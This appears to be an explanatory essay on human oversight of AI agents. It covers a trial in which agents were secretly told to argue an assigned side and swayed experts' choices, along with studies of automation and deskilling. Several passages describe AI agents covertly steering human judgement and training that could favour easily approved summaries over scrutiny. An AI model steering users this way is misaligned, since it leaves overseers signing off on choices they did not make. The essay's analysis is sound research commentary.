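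The answer can depend on these choices. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 6 per cent and operating costs per hectare by 4 per cent. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 2 per cent. Only the first measure clears the board's threshold, although both calculations are correct. Yield per hectare makes more sense if the cooperative is short of land, and yield per unit of cost if it is short of money.

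The method of comparison matters in the same way. Levels adjustment compares farms that enrolled with farms that didn't, allowing for recorded differences such as size. Difference-in-differences compares how much the two groups changed over time. If the enrolled farms were already 5 per cent ahead for reasons missing from the records, and are now 7 per cent ahead, levels adjustment estimates the service's effect at 7 per cent and difference-in-differences at about 2. But difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the service, which may be false.

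For each participant, a separate coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each of the five decisions. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this the agent's lean. The agent was instructed to make a strong but honest case for that option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that it was also told not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions.

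Without the coin flip, a high rate of agreement would prove little, because experts and agents may prefer the same method for the same good reasons. Because the coin flip had nothing to do with the farms, participants who ignored the agent would have chosen the option it leaned toward half the time on average, even if nearly all of them preferred the same option.

### What the coin flip changed

Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. If all 50 participants made all four decisions, that is about 172 out of 200.

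Some of those matches would have happened anyway, so Herdağdelen and colleagues also compared how often participants chose a given option when the agent favoured it and when it favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points. This is consistent with the 86 per cent match rate if the coin flip determined 72 per cent of the decisions and participants would have made the other 28 per cent the same way regardless. Half of that 28 per cent would match the agent's lean by chance, which gives 72 + 14 = 86 per cent.

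KIberblick reports that in 77 per cent of decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had one. It compares the effect to anchoring, in which the first figure or proposal people hear pulls their later judgements towards it. In 39 per cent of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so many participants may not have seen the decision as a judgement call.

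When participants had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other option, they switched in 60 per cent of cases, which anchoring does not explain. The estimated effect of the agent's opposition was 53 percentage points, which implies that they switched in about 7 per cent of cases when the agent agreed with them. The 60 per cent figure is probably based on few decisions, since participants seldom took a side first and the agent agreed with them about half of the time. But the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

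A good argument should sometimes change an analyst's mind, and someone who hadn't considered operating costs might be right to switch. But the agent could make a persuasive case for either option. If the coin had landed the other way, many of the same people would have heard good arguments for their original choice and kept it.

The agent's lean had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. It moved the share recommending a given policy by an estimated 17 percentage points. If the lean had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.069), so the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could lead people to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted. The estimated effect was 23 points, which was also not significant (p = 0.110). Each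 participant made only one recommendation, compared with four analytical choices, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The 17 points measure only the effect of the agent leaning towards one recommendation. Its leans on the four earlier choices could also affect the recommendation, by changing the estimate participants based it on. In a further analysis, those four leans alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one.

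Herdağdelen and colleagues call that analysis exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the results they planned to test. With 16 possible combinations of leans and only 50 participants, some of the accuracy may also come from fitting chance patterns in the data. Still, the result is consistent with the arithmetic of the task. An analyst can read the estimate, compare it with the board's threshold and make an independent recommendation, even though a coin flip determined the choices that produced the estimate.

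This also makes the division between "what" and "how" less reassuring. People tend to leave the "how" of an analysis to the agent, and choosing a measure or a weighting looks like part of it. In the cooperative's case, that choice could determine whether the farms kept their advice service.

### What the analysts said afterwards

Participants could recall most of their decisions accurately after the task, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that the researchers had set the agent's position, and participants who followed it every time were as confident in their recommendation as other participants.

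The trial doesn't establish that the experts failed to notice the agent's influence, though the headlines of both KIberblick and IT之家 suggest it. An analyst asked why they chose yield per hectare would naturally give a reason for using that measure, even if they remembered who suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along with the agent.

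Which of these happened makes little difference to a reviewer. A manager who reads the analyst's explanation will find a sensible argument in the analyst's name and no sign that it came from the agent. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Checking for mistakes won't reveal that influence either, because the analysis may be correct.

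### Faster work with fewer flaws

The agent also seems to have improved the technical work. Another 11 people did the analysis without it, and IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of their analyses (about 6 of 11) had serious flaws in the method or the code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with the agent (about 3 of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it, a saving of 28 per cent.

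A coin flip decided which option each agent favoured, but those 11 people chose to work without the agent. People who turn down a coding agent may write code more slowly or have less practice with this kind of analysis. Or they may be more skilled than average and confident that they don't need help. If so, the comparison would understate the agent's benefit. The gap in serious flaws is unlikely to be due to chance, but the trial can't show how much of it the agent caused.

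If the benefit is real, analysts' willingness to accept the agent's work helped with one part of the task but gave away control over another. An analyst who lets the agent write the code will usually get better code. But the code has to calculate some measure of productivity, so the agent may choose the measure when it writes the code. If the analyst then tests only whether the program runs correctly, it will pass, and the choice of measure will go unexamined.

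*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals with varying skill in data science as they used an agent on a hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test.

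The difference may be due to the participants, since everyone in Anthropic's trial had practised the relevant methods. The hiring test shows that expertise can protect people when there is an error to find. Anthropic's trial gives less reason to expect this for judgement calls. IT之家 reports that neither experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, though with 50 participants the trial could have missed a modest protective effect.

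### What the 86 per cent figure can't tell us

The hidden instructions are the main reason not to treat 86 per cent as a normal rate of deference. Without them, an agent might mention both options or recommend one less firmly. The trial shows only how much influence an agent can have when it argues honestly for one side.

Participants also had no particular knowledge of farming, although they knew how to estimate the effect of a policy. Just under a third had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. Someone who had worked with the cooperative for ten years would probably have firmer views on whether land or money mattered more. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and no farmer would lose anything if the recommendation was poor. People might think harder about a decision with real consequences, although they would often have less time for it.

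Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register a plan so that they can't choose their tests after seeing which ones give striking results, and late registration weakens that protection. This is a minor worry for the main finding, because a different choice of test probably couldn't have produced a 72-point effect. It would matter more for a borderline result, but the researchers reported both of their borderline results as not significant.

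### Is it a mistake to follow a defensible option?

Both options were defensible by design, so a participant who accepted the agent's choice did not make the kind of error a doctor makes by accepting a wrong diagnosis. If the options were equally good, letting the agent choose would even be sensible, because the analyst could spend the time saved on checking the code.

One reply is that the choice was random, so it took no account of the board's needs. Both measures of productivity were defensible, but they suited different questions, and a good analyst would try to find out which question the board was asking. If the analyst adopts the result because the agent argued well for it, nobody has considered whether land or money is scarcer, although the board will assume that its expert has.

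One weakness of this reply is that experts who work alone may also choose arbitrarily, by using the method they learned first or the one their software makes easiest. The trial doesn't show how carefully participants would have chosen without an agent. An arbitrary choice by the agent might be no worse for the cooperative than one by the analyst.

A second reply is that even if experts are often arbitrary, their different habits tend to make them disagree on judgement calls, and this variety may be lost in ordinary use, when many people use the same agent. The trial preserved it because separate coin flips gave participants' agents different leans. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigned leans, it chose the same combination of options in 91 per cent of 123 runs.

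Suppose three departments each assign an analyst to the same question, which involves one judgement call between two equally popular options. If the analysts choose independently, all three will agree 25 per cent of the time. If they all use an agent that favours the same option, and each follows it 86 per cent of the time, all three will agree about 64 per cent of the time. With four such choices, the chance that they agree on all of them rises from 1 in 256 to about 1 in 6. The 86 per cent figure comes from an agent instructed to argue a side, so the effect in practice may be smaller.

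The extra agreement is misleading because it hides how much the answer depends on the method. If one analyst reports a gain of 6 per cent and another reports 2, the board can see this and ask which method suits its purpose. If every analyst reports 6 per cent, the board will probably think the result is solid. The management scholar Nicolai Foss drew this conclusion from the trial in an essay that Heil (2026) discusses in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*. He wrote that organisations may need to distinguish several human approvals from several independent evaluations.

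Herdağdelen and colleagues raise the same concern about research on AI safety. If researchers use an AI agent to study whether AI systems are safe, the agent's leanings may settle some of the judgement calls. Several research groups could then reach the same conclusion partly because they used the same model.

### Formal and real authority

Foss describes the agent's influence using a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made in the 1990s between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, effective control over it. A manager may have the right to approve an investment, but if a subordinate gathered and analysed all the information, the manager often has little basis for choosing anything other than what the subordinate proposes. Rejecting the proposal blindly would usually be worse than accepting it, so the subordinate in effect makes the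 decision when the manager approves it.

Participants in the trial had all the formal authority. They could overrule the agent at any point, and the report went out under their names. Yet the agent's lean determined the result on most analytical choices. Foss acknowledges that the comparison with a subordinate is imperfect, because an AI agent doesn't have incentives in the usual sense. A subordinate may slant a proposal to win a bigger budget, whereas a coin flip decided which way the agent in the trial leaned.

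In the trial, the real authority that the expert loses lay with the researchers, who wrote the hidden instructions and settled the details by coin toss. In ordinary use, the company that trains a model shapes its leanings, perhaps unintentionally, and a business that deploys the model can add its own instructions. A fertiliser firm, for example, could offer farmers an agent that always makes an honest case for using yield per hectare as the measure, while leaving them free to choose another.

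In Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager defers because the subordinate knows more. The trial's participants had the data and the training to make the choices themselves, so a lack of information can't fully explain why they gave up control. Foss suggests that the trial bears mainly on independence of judgement. A reviewer who adopts the agent's assumptions before looking at the evidence may review the work conscientiously and still provide little independent scrutiny.

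Heil, who runs workshops on Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, describes a simple case of this. Users at one customer considered an answer verified because they had confirmed that its sources existed. The sources were out of date, which the users hadn't checked.

An organisation's rules can shift more real authority to the agent. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) gives the abstract of an essay by the law professor Thomas A. Smith, which discusses institutions that require people to justify a decision only when they depart from a machine's recommendation. An expert there can accept the agent's choice of measure without explanation but must write a memo to choose the other one, and will rarely do so if the difference seems small.

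Foss does not consider deferring to an agent undesirable in itself, since the agent may suggest better assumptions than the expert would have used. But an organisation that values an expert's signature as evidence of independent judgement needs another way to check whether the expert exercised any.

### From approving steps to interrupting them

Coding agents can keep a person in control by asking permission before each action. By default, Claude Code asks before it takes steps such as editing a file or running a command. The user can approve each step or change a setting so that the agent proceeds without asking.

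In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people use these controls as they gain experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

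Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. New users approve actions one at a time, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. That could be a better use of attention. After approving fifty harmless commands in a row, a person has good reason to stop reading them, as people do when their checks seldom find anything. Someone watching the overall direction may notice a problem that no single command reveals.

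The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active oversight than it seems. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing permission, while those who turn on automatic approval have to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people were correcting the agent less often overall. People who have used a coding agent 750 times may also differ from those who tried it a few times and gave up. The figures don't include how many of the agent's mistakes users failed to interrupt, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them.

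The data also come largely from software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface for developers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A programmer who lets an agent run can often find out afterwards whether the program works, but an analyst can't run a test that shows whether the cooperative should have measured yield per hectare.

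Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, identify three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. Approving each step is a form of monitoring, and interrupting combines monitoring with steering. All of these require the person to notice something worth questioning. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current products give people little help with this, because their interfaces include reminders to review and double-check the output but mostly don't give users the means to do so effectively.

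Permission requests are especially poorly suited to judgement calls. When an agent asks to run a program that compares farms by yield per hectare, the analyst sees a command that is safe and will work as intended. Approving it is reasonable, but the request doesn't show that the farms could be compared by another measure. The log then records that a person approved the step, and the organisation may take this as evidence that the person chose the measure.

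## Does handing over routine work wear away the skill needed to check it?

Someone who approves an agent's steps has to know the work well enough to question them, and people usually learn the work by doing it. Bainbridge argued that operators lose their skill once a machine takes over the task that kept them in practice. Researchers have looked for this effect in doctors, pilots and programmers, but their studies measure three different losses.

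| Loss | Example | Comparison that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An expert's skill fades | After years with AI, a doctor reads scans worse without it | The same doctors working without AI, before and after years of use, alongside doctors who never used it |
| A trainee never acquires the skill | A doctor who trained with AI cannot read scans alone | Trainees randomly assigned to learn with or without AI, all tested later without it |
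| Effort drops while the tool is in use | A doctor looks less carefully when AI is on | The same doctors in the same period, with AI on and with it off |

The remedy depends on the kind of loss. Lost effort can return at once, as it did when Mackworth's observers got a telephone call urging them to try harder. An expert whose skill has faded needs practice, and a trainee who never learned it has to start from the beginning.

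Researchers cannot tell these losses apart from records of how people use AI, because the records don't measure what people can do alone. Even a test without AI can mislead. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so AI may not explain the gap.

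### Experienced doctors and colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

AI often helps doctors find adenomas in more patients while it is switched on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* cites an Italian trial in which the rate rose from 40 to 54 per cent, but reports another randomised trial with no significant gain, in which experienced doctors found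 adenomas in 44 per cent of patients with AI and 43 per cent without.

Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who regularly use AI during colonoscopies perform without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the equipment automatically turned it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

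| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before. But they found only about 40 to 50 of these in each period, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

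Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work in a centre with AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. Workload may have risen even more, because the second figure leaves out each centre's first 100 examinations after AI arrived. Sánchez, who found no direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in any other study, adds that the season and the mix of patients could also have affected the results.

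The Hospitalist quotes the researchers' defence that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they took as a sign that behaviour had really changed. But a heavier workload could also have affected most of the doctors. The researchers were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher rates, and concluded that even highly skilled doctors can be influenced. Chance tends to produce the same pattern, though, because a centre whose rate was high by luck for three months will usually have a lower rate afterwards.

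Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking study that Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite in a letter about the Polish results makes this plausible. It found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when AI was on, as though they were waiting for the software to mark something. Doctors who fell into that habit with AI might have kept it when they worked without it.

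In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori call the study hypothesis-generating and note that deskilling could make AI look better in randomised trials than it is. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before they start using AI. After some months of using it, they find them in 30 per cent of patients with AI and 22 per cent without it. A trial at that point would show a gain of 8 percentage points, although the detection rate with AI is only 2 points higher than it was before doctors started using it.

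### What happened when doctors gave AI up

A larger Norwegian study, which Mori also worked on, found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimetres or more.

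| Share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, this group did about as well afterwards as at the start. The experienced doctors' performance barely changed. Three of the six found polyps less often at the end than at the beginning, and three found them more often, which is what chance would produce.

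The result is reassuring but does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 5 points to a rise of about 2. AI did not improve their detection while it was on, so they may have paid it little attention and had little chance to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

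Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might disappear once AI is gone, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. Alternatively, the Polish doctors may have mainly missed small adenomas, which the Norwegian measure doesn't count.

Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after a hospital introduced it. Three years is a more realistic period for skill to fade, but the doctors also gained three years' experience, which could have offset a loss.

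### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with heavy automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked them what they were thinking about.

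The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

Pilots need those mental skills to check the automation. A pilot who holds the aircraft level but doesn't know where it is won't notice that the computer is flying to the wrong place. A test of manual control alone could therefore make pilots look better prepared to supervise the computer than they are.

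Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation. If so, pilots can keep some of the skill by following what the computer is doing and anticipating its next step. But it may also be that pilots who already find navigation hard lose interest in it sooner.

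The experiment is weaker evidence that skills fade than it seems, because nobody had tested the pilots before they began using automation. Some may never have been good at navigating without a map. The finding that manual control lasts isn't settled either, because Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 aviation study as evidence that too much automation had diminished pilots' manual skills.

### Programmers who learn with AI

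A trainee may use AI from the first day, before having any skill to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how this affects learning with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a set of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, using written instructions and a web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

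Shen and Tamkin report that the group with AI scored 17 percentage points lower, although the gap they give, 4.15 points out of 27, is about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the chatbot, including one who spent 11 minutes.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had made more errors while programming (a median of three, compared with one) and had to work out what had gone wrong. The group with AI got less of this practice because the AI wrote correct code for them. The gap in this skill is the most worrying part of the result, because programmers who supervise AI need to find errors in code they didn't write.

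Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted people by how they had used the chatbot.

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check code and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
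| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These figures imply an average of about 51 per cent for the AI group, so people without AI must have averaged about two-thirds. AI users who asked about concepts or sought explanations therefore learned about as much as those without AI, or more. Those who asked only about concepts were also about as fast as the group without AI, which took 23 minutes. Typing out the chatbot's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so the benefit seems to have come from thinking about the code.

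People chose how to use the chatbot, so the table doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning. Those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The highest score also comes from only two people. The overall gap between people with and without AI is much better evidence, because AI access was assigned at random.

The experiment also measured learning over only about an hour. A programmer who learns less in that hour may catch up after two weeks of real work, or may keep asking AI and fall further behind. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need less human involvement than a chatbot, to harm learning more, but they did not test one.

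### Two studies of medical students

The findings of two 2026 studies of medical students seem to conflict on whether AI helps trainees reason. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) compare the studies in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* and suggest that supervision may explain the difference. But neither study tested what students could do without AI after learning with it.

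*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that gave 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to 111 students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. A third of the students saw no explanations with the questions, a third saw correct AI explanations, and a third saw plausible but misleading ones. Solan (2026) reports the results in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*.

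| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Students who saw no explanation were probably guessing, since they chose the right answer about one time in five and the wrong answer favoured by the misleading explanation about as often. The students had little knowledge to check explanations against, so it isn't surprising that misleading ones swayed them.

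Correct explanations helped surprisingly little. Students given one chose the right answer only 23 per cent of the time, whereas those given a misleading explanation chose the answer it pointed to about 64 per cent of the time (70 per cent of the 91 per cent they got wrong). Students who can't tell good explanations from bad should follow both equally often. The two sets of explanations probably differed in more than their accuracy, for example in how plainly they pointed to an answer. Teng and colleagues conclude that misinformation does more harm than correct guidance does good, but those other differences could account for much of the imbalance.

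The other study, *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), followed 372 students for 12 months while they worked in hospitals, where they used AI to help with diagnosis under the supervision of senior doctors. Students who used it more at the start tended to score higher for critical thinking later, after allowing for their earlier scores. The association was modest, with each standard deviation of extra use linked to a score 0.24 standard deviations higher.

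Yang and colleagues think that using AI taught students to understand and question it, and that this improved their critical thinking. They attribute 38 per cent of the association between AI use and critical thinking to this process, although the effects they report (0.142 out of 0.237) imply 60 per cent. More seriously, as Ong and colleagues point out, the measures came from self-report questionnaires. A student who feels more critical after a year with AI may not be better at spotting a wrong diagnosis. Keener students may also have used AI more and improved faster for other reasons.

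Supervision could still be important. When a student and the AI disagree, a senior doctor can tell the student which one was wrong, but the students in the trial by Teng and colleagues had nobody to ask. The two studies also differed in the students' experience, the type of AI, the duration and what the researchers measured, so comparing them can't show that supervision caused the difference in results.

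Trainees may also fail to learn because automation has taken over the work they would have learned from. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that the tasks juniors learn from are the ones most likely to go to AI agents, at least in the short term. At a bank where software settles all ordinary loan applications, a new officer may never handle one. Teaching that officer to use AI well would not replace the missing practice. The paper proposes deliberately giving juniors some of these tasks, with AI help that is withdrawn as they improve.

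### Does oversight damage the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that a person who oversees an AI agent does less of the work that builds understanding, such as looking for evidence and weighing alternatives. The person's skill and critical thinking decline, and novices may never develop them. The agent also produces more material than anyone can review, so the person relies on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary or assuming that the agent will follow its plan. The person is then least able to help in the rare and difficult cases where oversight matters most.

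Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could make the agents themselves harder to oversee. Companies often train AI systems on people's reactions to their output. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and a company treats their approval as a sign of good work, training may favour confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve. Reviewers would then have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and don't cite an experiment in which all of it has been observed.

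Much of the cited evidence concerns lower effort rather than lost ability. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. This suggests that they did less of the thinking themselves, but not that they could no longer write alone. Programmers also complain that approving an agent's work is tedious, which is evidence about attention rather than ability. The Polish study comes closer to showing that ability declines, but a change of habit could explain its result.

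The slogan also fails to distinguish using AI from overseeing it. Doctors who wait for software to mark a growth are using it but hardly overseeing it. The pilots in the 747 simulator who paid attention to the automation did better at the mental side of flying. Active oversight may therefore preserve some skill, though Mitchell and colleagues reasonably counter that current products make it difficult.

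They also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent carries out a plan with many steps that the person has to keep track of as it happens. They argue, too, that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The comparison with search engines does seem weak, but people may still be able to adapt. Some of the programmers learning Trio worked out for themselves how to use AI without learning less.

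### When a skill can safely lapse

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing a skill isn't necessarily harmful, because when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to other things. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the use of calculators and autopilots. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter.

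The figures used earlier show why this could be worthwhile. Detection was 28 per cent before AI, and is now 30 per cent with it and 22 per cent without. If the hospital uses AI for every patient, the AI would have to fail in more than a quarter of examinations for patients to be worse off overall than they were before it was introduced. The hospital may also be able to postpone most colonoscopies during a breakdown. Airlines have a much stronger reason to maintain manual skills, because a pilot can't postpone a landing.

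Van de Sande and colleagues consider a loss of skill unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the abilities people need if the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. A fallback works best when the AI is absent, because everyone can see the blank screen. If a software update makes the AI miss a certain kind of growth, someone has to notice the problem before anyone turns to the fallback, and that person may well be a doctor who has stopped searching for growths without help.

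Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors who look for the software's marks will miss serrated lesions that it doesn't mark. These growths look different from ordinary adenomas and are harder to detect. In the trial reported in *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, experienced doctors found serrated lesions in 27 per cent of patients with AI and 11 per cent without it, which is some evidence against this worry. Whether a skill can lapse safely therefore depends on which mistakes a particular system makes, and these can change with each new version.

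Calculators are a favourable comparison for automation because they almost never get the sum they are given wrong. Ong and colleagues note that schools adapted to calculators by protecting basic arithmetic and putting more emphasis on reasoning, but also report concerns that the comparison fails for AI, which is taking over judgement and interpretation as well. Someone who can't do long division can still see that a £4,000 lunch bill is wrong, but a doctor who can no longer interpret a scan may have no similar rough check on an AI's reading of it.

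### What would settle the dispute

Mitchell and colleagues and van de Sande and colleagues could both accept that unaided skill declines, but they disagree about how much this matters. To resolve the disagreement, researchers would have to measure both what people can do alone and how many of the machine's errors they catch.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a simple measure of the change in unaided skill:

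> drift = (later score without AI − earlier score without AI) ÷ time between the tests

Two tests can't show whether a decline in skill will continue. In the Polish figures, detection fell by 6 points in three months. If it kept falling at that rate, the doctors would find no adenomas after about 14 months, which nobody expects. Repeated tests over several years would show whether detection dropped once, as it might after a change of habit, or kept falling. Researchers would also need a comparison group without AI, since doctors may improve or decline for other reasons.

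People's unaided skill is a poor measure of how well they catch an AI's errors. In the heartbeat experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer were as accurate in their first answers at the end as at the start, yet many of them still followed an AI that was always wrong. But people probably can't catch many errors without some skill. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation cut laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21 per cent but left physicians' accuracy steady. Resistance to the wrong advice also rose with clinical experience. The comparison doesn't show how much skill a physician could lose before becoming as easy to mislead as a layperson.

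A good study would randomly assign hospitals to use AI all the time, to use it with regular periods of practice without it, or to carry on as before. Every six months, doctors in all three groups would examine a set of recordings without AI. They would also examine a second set with AI that was wrong on some recordings, so that researchers could calculate their detection rate. Enforcing the rules for several years would be difficult. In two pilot versions of the Trio experiment, between a quarter and a third of people assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

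If doctors became worse at detection without AI but still caught the AI's errors when using it, van de Sande and colleagues would be right that the hospital could do without the lost skill. If doctors who used AI all the time came to miss more of its errors than the other groups did, Mitchell and colleagues' case would be much stronger. The hospital would then need someone other than those doctors to notice when the AI was failing.

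## Which parts of a decision can be handed over?

An organisation that wants people to catch a machine's errors can have them handle some stages of every decision, though this tends to weaken their grasp of each case. It can instead divide the work by case, but then nobody looks at most cases.

### Dividing the work by stage

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if the machine did more within one of the four stages, or if it took on a later stage, for example by selecting a decision as well as analysing the information.

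The experiments reported their results too differently to average them directly, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how closely the ranks followed the degree of automation. A correlation of 1 means the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
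| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine work, but people did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effect on workload was less certain. With more automation, people reported less work in six experiments, more in two and no difference in four, and the average effect was not statistically significant.

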